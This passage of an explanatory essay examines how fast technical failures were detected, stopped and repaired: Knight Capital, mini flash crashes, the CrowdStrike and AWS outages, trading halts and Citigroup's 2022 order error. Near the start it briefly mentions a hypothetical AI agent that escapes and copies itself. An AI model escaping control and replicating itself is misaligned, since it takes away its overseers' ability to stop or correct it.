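Finally, a firm that has enough capital but not enough cash needs a lender, an investor or an orderly takeover of its business. Otherwise it has to sell its assets at whatever price it can get, which may use up its remaining capital. Knight found investors within days because it still had a valuable business and they could buy most of it cheaply. *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients* (Goff, 2012) reported that the investors included some of Knight's own clients, who may also have wanted to keep it running. If Knight's positions had been three times as large, about $320 million of the $400 million would have gone to cover its shortfall, making the same deal far less attractive. And if the fault had hit several trading firms at once, some of the likely rescuers would have needed help too.

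Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for very large deployers, because bankruptcy would come too late if such a company had already brought down civilization. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they want policy to favour decentralization and resilience. Knight's case partly supports them, because its customers had other firms to turn to.

But their exception is probably too narrow. It should cover any firm whose systems can do more damage than the firm can pay for, whether or not the firm dominates its industry. Their other exception, an obscure company's agent that escapes and copies itself, is far more exotic than what happened at Knight. A technician left old code on one server, colleagues trying to fix the problem activated the same code on the other seven, and within 45 minutes the firm held positions worth more than four times its equity.

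## Why do most small flash crashes correct themselves?

A mini flash crash is usually over before anyone notices it, whereas Knight kept losing money until its staff stopped its orders. The price often recovers because traders or their programs buy at the low price. This is the strongest support for the view that machine-speed failures stay bounded, because the recovery doesn't require a safeguard such as a trading halt, or a person who reacts in time to cancel anything. But full recoveries are less common than the name "flash crash" suggests, and they depend on conditions that sometimes fail.

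### How one order can move a price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell a share. Suppose the cheapest offer to sell is at $50.02 and the offers to buy look like this:

| Offer to buy at | Shares wanted | Shares sold to a 1,000-share order |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $49.98 | 200 | 200 |
| $49.90 | 100 | 100 |
| $49.20 | 400 | 400 |
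| $48.50 | 1,000 | 0 |

A trader now sends an order to sell 1,000 shares immediately at whatever price is available. The exchange fills the order from the highest bid down, so the last 400 shares sell for $49.20, and the price falls 1.6 percent almost instantly. If buyers had wanted 1,000 shares at $50.00, the order would not have moved the price.

The company's value hasn't changed, so whoever bought the 400 shares at $49.20 can expect to resell them near $50 and make about $320. Other traders want the same profit, so one program bids $49.30, another bids $49.60, and competition pushes the best bid back toward $50. The recorded price can recover even sooner, because the order did not touch the offers to sell. If the next trader happens to buy, that trade goes through at $50.02 and the chart shows a full recovery.

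Real order books fit this explanation. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) compares Goldman Sachs shares, which had 124 mini flash crashes in 2008, with Apple shares, which had nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's had offers at almost every level.

US trading rules can make the gaps worse. Suppose a second exchange displays an offer to buy 100 shares at $50.00 and, behind it, an offer to buy 2,000 shares at $49.97. The rules protect only the best offer on each exchange, so a trader can sell 100 shares on the second exchange and send the rest to the first, where they sell at prices down to $49.20, even though a buyer on the second exchange would have paid $49.97. Traders do this with a fast type of order called an intermarket sweep order.

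Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed 68 percent of 5,140 events to sweep orders. They studied four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. The average event moved the price about 2.5 percent in 0.4 seconds. In one example, Goldman's shares fell $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in that fall, 57 came from sweep orders. Many of these events happened while buyers on other exchanges were still making plenty of offers at better prices, which probably helps to explain the quick recoveries.

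### Single large orders or feedback between programs?

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) gives the best-known count, 18,520 events in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. To qualify, a price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. The count includes sudden rises as well as falls, whether or not the price later recovered, so it does not show how many prices recovered.

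Johnson and colleagues think these events come from interaction between programs. They found about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as events lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. They think this is because programs must be simple to work at these speeds, which leaves few possible strategies, so many programs use the same one. In their mathematical model, traders watch recent price changes and follow whichever of their strategies has worked best lately. When there are more traders than strategies, groups of them unintentionally buy or sell together and the price moves sharply. Some of the model's crashes rebound without outside intervention, but others do not rebound.

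Braun and colleagues tested this explanation on 5,529 events in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. If many programs were reacting to each other, the price should move in a series of small steps. But in 57 percent of the falls and 60 percent of the jumps, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 percent. A person could have sent an order like that, as a Citigroup trader did by mistake in May 2022. The study's timestamps were accurate only to the nearest second, which is a weakness because the events last milliseconds.

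Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with much more precise data for 2014 and 2021 and again found that single large price steps were common. They attribute these steps to brief gaps in the order book, which open when traders cancel offers. The next large order then exposes the gap. They do not rule out other causes, but found most events just after the market opens or closes, when offers are scarce.

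This is probably the better explanation for most mini flash crashes, and it makes them less useful as evidence about emergent failures. The thousands of recoveries mainly show that a market can absorb a sudden shock, and much less about whether it can stop programs that keep setting each other off, as they did in 2010.

These events were still happening in 2021. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, each time in 100 heavily traded US shares. American Airlines alone had 444 of the 2021 events in a single day, during that January's short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares back. Even without those 444, the 2021 count is nearly double that of 2014. The 100 companies were somewhat different in the two years, and the counts stop at 2021.

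### How often prices return

Braun and colleagues measured recovery as the share of the original price move that later trades reversed. If a price falls from $50 to $49.20 and then rises to $49.80, it has regained 60 of the 80 cents it lost, a recovery of 75 percent.

About a quarter of the events had recovered by at least 80 percent after a single trade, but fewer than 40 percent recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30 percent recovered by less than a fifth. Henrichs and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 and 2021. Most prices stayed at the extreme right after the event, and the first 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether the recovery would be nearly complete.

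A price that stays down may be correct. Financial companies accounted for almost half of the events in 2007 and 2008, and investors had good reasons to mark down bank shares in those years. Some of the unreversed falls may have been ordinary price changes that happened unusually fast. Braun and colleagues did not separate these from mistakes, so their figures probably understate how often the market corrects a wrong price. A hundred trades can also pass quickly in a busy share, so some prices may have recovered later.

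The clearest evidence that prices can recover without a trading halt comes from the UK. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018) examines 40 sudden moves in the share prices of large and medium-sized companies between January 2014 and June 2015. This research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, excludes events that triggered a circuit breaker on the London Stock Exchange and includes only those in which at least half of the move reversed within 30 minutes. It therefore can't show how often prices recover, but it documents 40 substantial recoveries without a halt on the main exchange. The US evidence is less clear, because Johnson and colleagues think automatic responses by exchanges may have caused some of the rebounds.

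Trading conditions can stay worse than normal after the price recovers. Golub and colleagues report that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell averaged 0.24 percent of the price in the minute before an event and 0.58 percent in the minute afterwards, so trading cost more than twice as much. Aquilina and colleagues also found fewer offers in the order book after the UK events, and the recoveries took much longer than the initial moves.

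### Three larger reversals

On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and then fell almost all the way back within 12 minutes. *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues on the staff of five US agencies, describes how the yield on ten-year bonds fell 0.16 percentage points between 9:33 and 9:39 am and had almost recovered by 9:45. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price rose a little over 1 percent. The staff found no single cause and no news that would explain the move. According to the full report, which the SEC also published, trading was six to ten times heavier than usual and the market continued to function.

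On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped within minutes, then recovered within minutes as the news agency and the White House denied the report. Traders' buying pushed prices back up, but this recovery also needed people to establish that the report was false.

The pound's fall on October 7, 2016, was the largest of the three and the least fully reversed. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) is the official account, from the Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own. Just after midnight in London, the pound fell from $1.26 to $1.1491 in 38 seconds, a drop of almost 9 percent. Within another minute or so it was trading between $1.20 and $1.22. By 12:20 am it had regained roughly three quarters of the loss and settled about 2.2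 percent below its starting point.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safeguards paused trading in pound futures for ten seconds that night and then stopped the futures price from going below a set limit. The pound kept falling on other trading platforms for 26 seconds after the pause began, and the BIS could not tell whether the pause had improved or worsened conditions there. Some traders later agreed to cancel trades or change their prices. The pound's recovery is therefore weaker evidence for unaided self-correction than the bond market's.

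### What the correction depends on

Buyers step in only if they have some idea of what the asset is worth apart from its latest price. A US government bond promises fixed payments, so a sudden price change without news looks like a mistake. Less than four months after the UK voted to leave the European Union, it was much harder to say what a pound should be worth. The pound could settle 2.2 percent lower, and no one could show that the new price was wrong.

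Newly listed shares have no past prices to compare the current price with. According to Golub and colleagues, when BATS, a US exchange operator, listed its own shares in March 2012, they began trading at $15.25 and fell to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. The selling again came from sweep orders. The company withdrew the shares later that day, so the price could not recover.

Buyers also need money they are free to use at that moment. The pound fell during early Asian trading, and the BIS found that the staff on duty had less experience with the currency and lower limits on the risks they could take. These limits could stop a trader from buying even if he knew the pound was priced too low. According to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, investment banks and other dealers then left the market, which made the fall worse.

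Researchers disagree about who supplies this money. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, studied the largest 0.1 percent of ten-second price changes and found that high-frequency traders, on average, traded against these moves, which helped steady prices. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* finds instead that, in flash crashes, fast traders added to the selling pressure and slower traders bought at the discounted price. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found that fast traders did not start the events but did make them worse. They also warn that the answer depends heavily on how researchers identify the events. The price can recover if either fast or slower traders buy.

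But Brogaard and colleagues found this helpful behaviour only when a single share moved. When several shares moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders took more from the order book than they added. Traders have good reasons to do this. Buying one fallen share is a small bet, and the stable prices of similar shares suggest that the fall is a mistake. If fifty shares fall together, buying them all takes far more money, and the fall looks more like a response to real news.

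Most mini flash crashes happen alone. Braun and colleagues found only one crash in 91 percent of the seconds that had any. Crashes that happen in the same second can be closely related, though. In one second on December 10, 2008, they found eight separate crashes on several exchanges, all in the shares of energy companies.

Borrowing can connect assets that have nothing else in common. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and $400 million of loans, and its lender requires its holdings to be worth no more than five times its own money. If the holdings fall 2 percent, from $500 million to $490 million, the fund's own money falls to $90 million. It may then hold only $450 million of assets, so it has to sell $40 million. It might sell assets whose prices had not moved, and those prices then fall too. Lower prices normally attract buyers, but these may force other funds that hold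 the same assets to sell as well.

Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, simulated how flash crashes spread between assets by combining a realistic order book for each asset with a network of indebted funds that owned some of the same assets. Under some conditions, forced selling was enough to carry a crash from one asset to the next and bankrupt a series of funds. In some circumstances, however, more overlap between the funds' holdings made the system more stable. The simulation shows that such a chain is possible, but not how likely it is in a real market. Paulin and colleagues also measured how much time regulators would have to intervene while a crash was spreading, and their results suggest that precautions would work better than trying to react.

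## How was the CrowdStrike outage repaired?

In July 2024 CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to get all their machines working again. A crashed computer may stay down until someone repairs it, whereas a share price can recover within seconds because traders profit from buying at the low price.

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor, which runs on each of a customer's laptops, desktops and servers. The sensor watches what other programs do and can block those that behave like an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensors new detection rules. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike senior vice president told Congress that the outage began with one of these routine updates and was not a cyberattack.

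### How one rule crashed the computers

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the memory, the hardware and every other program. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security companies do this because a tool in the kernel can see activity across the whole computer and start before malicious software does. It is also harder for an intruder to switch off, even one with an administrator's access, and it may run faster. The drawback is that errors in the kernel are much more serious. A user can reopen a word processor after it crashes, but kernel code can't restart like that, so one error can bring down the whole computer.

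CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature added in February 2024. The feature detects attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to pass data to each other. The feature's definition listed 21 values that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The missing value caused no trouble for almost five months. Every rule for the feature had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look for the value. On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific 21st value. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity involving a pipe, the sensor went to the place in memory where the 21st value should have been, tried to use what it found there and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's investigation and Microsoft's analysis of crash reports both led to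 this diagnosis, though Microsoft had an interest in showing that Windows was not to blame.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike ran new rules through a program called the Content Validator, but it passed the faulty rule because it compared the rule with the definition, which listed 21 values. The automated tests for the feature all used the wildcard. The sensor also lacked a standard bounds check, which confirms that an item exists before the program reads it.

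According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rule because it had tested the feature in March, it trusted the validator, and four earlier releases had caused no trouble. But none of those four releases needed the 21st value, so they could not have revealed the fault. The argument that machine-speed failures stay bounded could go wrong in the same way if the next failure depends on a condition absent from all the earlier ones.

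CrowdStrike also released the rule without a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a small group of machines and checks for problems before sending it to more. It already staged changes to the sensor's code, which went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions of the sensor behind. Neither precaution applied to detection rules, which CrowdStrike wanted to deliver quickly.

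Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1 percent of the total. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to only 1 percent of those devices and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staged rollouts predated the CrowdStrike outage. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalls that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, crashed computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages and moving code out of the kernel. It also built a way for a computer to return automatically to a working state after an error, which is what CrowdStrike's customers needed most in 2024.

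### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and replaced it with a good version at 05:27. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that were offline for all 78 minutes. Based on Microsoft's estimate of the number of affected computers, it reached an average of about 1,800 of them per second.

Replacing the file on CrowdStrike's servers did little for a computer that had already crashed. When the computer restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the same faulty rule from the disk and often crashed Windows again. The computer had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file.

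Some computers managed to download the corrected file before crashing again. Microsoft's support page *KB5042421* mentions customers who succeeded by restarting several times. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a network cable instead of Wi-Fi, because a wired computer connects to the internet considerably faster and so has a better chance of finishing the download in time.

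For the others, someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, delete the faulty file, and restart. The procedure was simple, but in most cases someone had to be at the machine. heise online's *CrowdStrike outages* blamed the severity of the outage mainly on this need for physical access to each device.

Many companies also encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, so the person doing the repair might need a recovery key. The key is 48 digits long, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Issues Repair Tool for PCs Impacted by CrowdStrike Outage*. A company whose keys were on a server that had also crashed would have had to repair that server first.

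Microsoft released a tool that ran from a USB stick and deleted the file automatically. One version might need the recovery key, while another often avoided it but needed an administrator's account on the computer (Microsoft, 2024). Either way, someone had to plug in the stick and choose it from the startup menu. Computers that could not use USB sticks could start from a repair server on the same local network.

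Cloud customers had an easier job, because their servers were virtual machines whose disks they could move remotely. An administrator could detach the disk from a crashed server, attach it to a working one, delete the file and put the disk back. Administrators could also restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09.

Repair also depended on computers that had not crashed. An administrator needed a working Windows computer to make the USB stick, and a user who had to look up a recovery key needed a phone or a second device. These were usually easy to find because the outage left more than 99 percent of the world's Windows machines unaffected.

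Microsoft initially assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and Microsoft (2024) later reported that it had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock. But customers' own staff must have done most of the work. If each of the 8.5 million repairs took 15 minutes, the total would be about 2.1 million hours, or 425 hours for each of 5,000 engineers. Some computers took less effort to recover, but others required someone to find a recovery key or travel to another building.

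CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on July 22. The next day it added the faulty file to its list of known threats. This could repair a computer stuck in a cycle of restarts if the computer had a strong enough network connection. By July 24 the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of what it had been before the update, and by July 29 it was about 99 percent.

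These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the repair look more complete than it was. If 300 of a company's 1,000 computers crash and its staff repair 270, then 97 percent of its computers are online, although a tenth of the crashed ones still don't work. CrowdStrike also says that the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so a few machines might still have been broken on July 29 without showing up in the 99 percent figure.

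### The AWS outage of October 2025

The October 19–20, 2025, outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was closer to an emergent failure than the CrowdStrike outage was, because it began when automated components interfered with each other. The main source is Amazon's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025).

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. Amazon's equipment changes constantly, so software keeps the addresses up to date. One component, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently so that the system keeps working if one fails.

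Just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, two of the Enactors collided:

1. The first Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced this new plan with its own, which was now very old.
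4. The second Enactor was clearing out old plans and deleted the one that the first had just put into effect.

The database's name in that region no longer led to any address, so programs could not open new connections to it. The deletion also kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to correct the system's state by hand.

Amazon calls this a latent defect, and "design error" is also a reasonable description. But both Enactors were following their normal procedure when they collided, and one Enactor alone could not have caused the collision. Amazon ran three copies to make the system more reliable, so the failure supports Perrow's suspicion that safety devices can add new ways to fail.

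Amazon's engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 am, after repairing some internal tools that also depended on the database. By then, the outage had caused further failures that continued after the database came back.

The worst problems were in EC2, Amazon's service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes, which requires the database. During the outage many of these check-ins lapsed. When the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to a huge number of servers, but the work took so long that attempts expired and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines at 4:14 am. That cleared the queues, and by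 5:28 am the software was back in contact with all the servers.

New virtual servers still had trouble connecting to the network because of a backlog of settings. Automated health checks then wrongly flagged healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which caused more connection errors. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 am. In 2010, trading firms' automatic pauses had similarly removed buyers when they were needed.

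| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until engineers corrected the original fault | 78 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Time until service was largely back | Just under 11 days, for about 99 percent of sensors | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Main reason for the delay | Staff had to reach crashed computers one by one | Dependent services had failures and backlogs of their own |

AWS probably recovered faster because Amazon controlled the equipment and its engineers could work on many machines at once. CrowdStrike could correct its own file centrally, but the crashed computers belonged to its customers. Amazon was also able to disable the automation that had caused the outage, the Planner and Enactors, worldwide until it could fix them.

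Recovery still wasn't complete after 14 and a half hours. Engineers restored service to the last affected customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, at 4:05 the next morning. Other customers had avoided much of the trouble because virtual servers already running kept running, and some customers had copies of their databases in other regions.

### Why people could repair these faults

The CrowdStrike fault was static and every affected computer had the same bad file, so once engineers had identified it, the same instructions worked almost everywhere. The file did not copy itself to other machines or return after someone deleted it, and the rest of the computer was usually intact. A week's delay was expensive for a hospital or an airline, but it did not make the file harder to delete.

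The AWS outage was harder to repair because the system kept changing. More check-ins lapsed while engineers worked on the addresses, and solving one problem exposed the next. But none of the software changed its behaviour to get around the repairs. When engineers reduced the load, the queues cleared, and when they switched off a harmful check, it stayed off until they turned it back on. They could also trace each problem to a particular component, although finding a remedy sometimes took hours.

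Criminals adapted to the CrowdStrike outage by distributing malicious software disguised as a repair manual and as a CrowdStrike update, according to the company's guidance page. This made the repair more dangerous, but the criminals did not control the original fault. If they had, they could have given the faulty file a different name on each computer or reinfected machines after technicians repaired them. Technicians would then have had to diagnose each computer separately, and the number of repaired machines could have fallen.

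## Did automatic safeguards or people stop these failures?

In the four standard cases, software, staff and buyers looking for a profit each did part of the work.

| | What detected the failure | What stopped it from spreading | What restored normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Exchange software, in the last second of the futures fall; trading firms' own price checks | A five-second automatic pause and new buyers, about 13 minutes after the large sell order began | Buyers, by about 3:00 pm; officials cancelled the worst trades after the close |
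| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff, after the market opened at 9:30; nobody had acted on automatic emails sent from 8:01 | Staff, after about 45 minutes | Six firms that invested $400 million five days later |
| Typical mini flash crash | Traders' programs, almost immediately | The large order ran out, often in under a second | Buyers, but fewer than 40 percent of prices recovered fully within 100 trades |
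| CrowdStrike, 2024 | People, some time in the first 78 minutes | CrowdStrike's staff, who replaced the file after 78 minutes | Technicians, who took just under 11 days to get about 99 percent of sensors online |

Automatic controls worked within seconds where they existed, but an emergency control played a large part in stopping the failure only in 2010. People handled most of the aftermath. They found the faults, restarted the systems, decided which trades to cancel and paid for the losses.

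Halting trading is easier to automate than diagnosing a fault or cancelling a trade. A program can halt trading by comparing one number with a limit, and in 2010 the exchange's software did so without having to determine whether the selling was a mistake, a fraud or a response to real news. Diagnosing a fault requires that kind of knowledge, and cancelling a trade also requires a judgment about who should lose money.

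### How the market halts work

US share markets have two kinds of automatic halt, one for the whole market and one for single securities. Both took their current form after the 2010 crash.

Trading halts across the market when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms. Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday. If it falls to 4,650 at 11:00 am, all trading in shares and share options stops until 11:15. Each limit can cause only one halt a day, so the next comes at 4,350 and also lasts 15 minutes. Neither halt applies from 3:25 pm onward. If the index reaches 4,000 at any time, the market closes for the day.

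The rule for single securities is called limit up–limit down. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe how it worked in 2015. For most of the day, nobody could trade a large company's shares at more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If that average was $50, the limits were $47.50 and $52.50. If the cheapest offer to sell dropped to $47.50 and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, trading in the shares paused everywhere for at least five minutes. If buyers took the offers at $47.50 within 15 seconds, trading continued.

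This band would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. But it moves with the average price, so a share that falls slowly enough can lose a lot of value over a day without triggering a pause. That is partly deliberate. NYSE's *LULD Plan* says the pauses are meant to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", meaning real changes in what a share is worth.

The market-wide halt also limits how fast the market falls more than how far. Jay Woods, a former floor governor of the New York Stock Exchange, told IT Brew that the market can never again fall 22 percent in a day, as it did in October 1987, because trading would stop at 20 percent. That limit applies to a single day, so the market can keep falling the next morning.

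### Four halts in March 2020

The 7 percent limit halted the market on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On March 16 the halt came one second after the opening. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 percent on those days, so on three of them it ended below the level that triggered the halt.

The halts may still have worked, because investors were reacting to real news and prices had no reason to return to where they started. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. After trading resumed, prices soon became about as steady as on other volatile days that spring. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have behaved without a halt.

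Even this automatic system relied on people. Each day, staff at the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the limit. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened for the announcement and halted futures by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during that delay. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts.

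A one-minute delay mattered little in March 2020. In 2010, the futures price fell 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before the pause, so a one-minute delay would have been much too long.

Reopening went fairly well. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. They reopened fastest on March 18, and the Working Group suggests that practice from the three earlier halts helped.

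### More than a thousand pauses on August 24, 2015

The halts worked less well on August 24, 2015, when a worldwide sell-off reached the US. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) is the main account, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 am, but by 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price.

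SPY fell more than 7 percent, but the market-wide halt was not triggered because the official index was down only 5.2 percent at its lowest. The index uses prices from each share's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. If half of an index by value has not opened and the other half has fallen 8 percent, the index shows a fall of only 4 percent.

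So the safeguard was relying on a bad measurement just when the market was falling fastest. The market turned out not to need it, because SPY made up much of its fall within five minutes, while a halt at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50.

The pauses in single securities did start, 1,278 times in total, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many were in exchange-traded funds. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, report that 302 of the 1,569 US funds paused at least once. They found that funds with the biggest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that a sharp drop in the number of offers also made a pause more likely.

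Late openings and pauses made these funds hard to price. Suppose a fund held $10 of each of ten shares on Friday, and four of them are not trading on Monday morning. If those four could be down by anything from 5 to 20 percent, together they are worth between $32 and $38, so the fund's value is uncertain by $6. A dealer who normally buys and sells within a few cents of the fund's value has to offer a much worse price or not trade at all. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) reports a speech in which Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, made the same general point, that dealers can value a fund reliably only if its holdings are trading smoothly.

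Exchanges also had different procedures for reopening a security after a pause. ICI, the fund industry's trade group, thinks this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility. But the late openings can't explain all of the volatility, because a large fund that holds Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, and Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. The pauses may have prevented some absurd trades, but they also deprived dealers of prices they needed to value other securities.

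### Can a halt make people sell sooner?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Suppose a fund has bought shares with borrowed money, the market is down 6 percent, and trading will stop at 7 percent. If trading stops and more bad news arrives, the fund can't sell to repay its lender, so it has a reason to sell now even if it would otherwise have waited. Buyers have a reason to hold back, since they may be unable to resell what they buy. Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the way more sellers and fewer buyers then push the price toward the limit.

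*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical market that doesn't. In the model, as the price approaches the limit that triggers a halt, the breaker makes the price much more volatile, increases trading, and makes the market more likely to reach the limit. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the breaker tends to lower share prices. The published study includes data that support the model's predictions. Halts in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall.

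China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. New market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on January 4 and again on January 7, and the authorities had to withdraw this automatic safeguard within days to protect the market. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts did not stabilise the market, made prices slower to reflect available information, and contributed to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not apply everywhere.

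The SEC argued in 2010 that trading halts give traders time to reconsider their strategies and reset their algorithms. Some evidence from March 2020 supports this. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

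The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, Global Trading reports, which challenges the magnet effect. But those halts are a poor test, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening and left traders little time to react to the approaching limit during normal trading. Before the fourth, on March 18, traders had more than two hours, and the exchanges' working group describes a gradual fall with no sudden break, which is mild evidence against a strong magnet effect in the US.

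In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, also questioned whether the US market needed so many pauses when it was reacting to a major real shock. A halt is easier to justify when prices are falling because of a mistake, but software that measures only prices can't distinguish a mistake from a real shock. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents another model that produces a magnet effect, and suggests that the effect would be weaker if volatility, rather than a fixed price, triggered the halt.

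### Citigroup's $444 billion order

In Citigroup's trading error of May 2, 2022, automatic controls and people each succeeded in some ways and failed in others within 15 minutes. The timeline here comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. Most of the amounts come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

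A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had separate boxes for the order's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. Its price feed was down, so the software had multiplied the number of units by −1, and the field showed −58 million, which looked like the intended $58 million sale.

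At 8:56 am a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader was able to dismiss most of them all at once and did so. Another pop-up showed that the remaining order was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The table shows roughly what happened to the $444 billion.

| What happened | Amount |
|---|---|
| Automatic limits blocked it before selling began | $255 billion |
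| Automatic controls suspended it during selling | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | About $25 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94 percent of the order. But a limit on the total value would have stopped all of it, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Another control suspended the sale of any share whose price had moved too far, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

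The people responsible for monitoring did badly. An employee covering for colleagues on leave received 284 alerts in six seconds and did not pass them on. Staff on the same desk noticed the market falling and searched the news for a cause, without realising that their own firm was causing the fall. A separate monitoring team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after it was over.

The trader found the error almost by chance at 9:07, when they opened a different screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded a trade correctly. They expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the screen showed an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

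By then, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent, though the drop lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

### What deserves the credit

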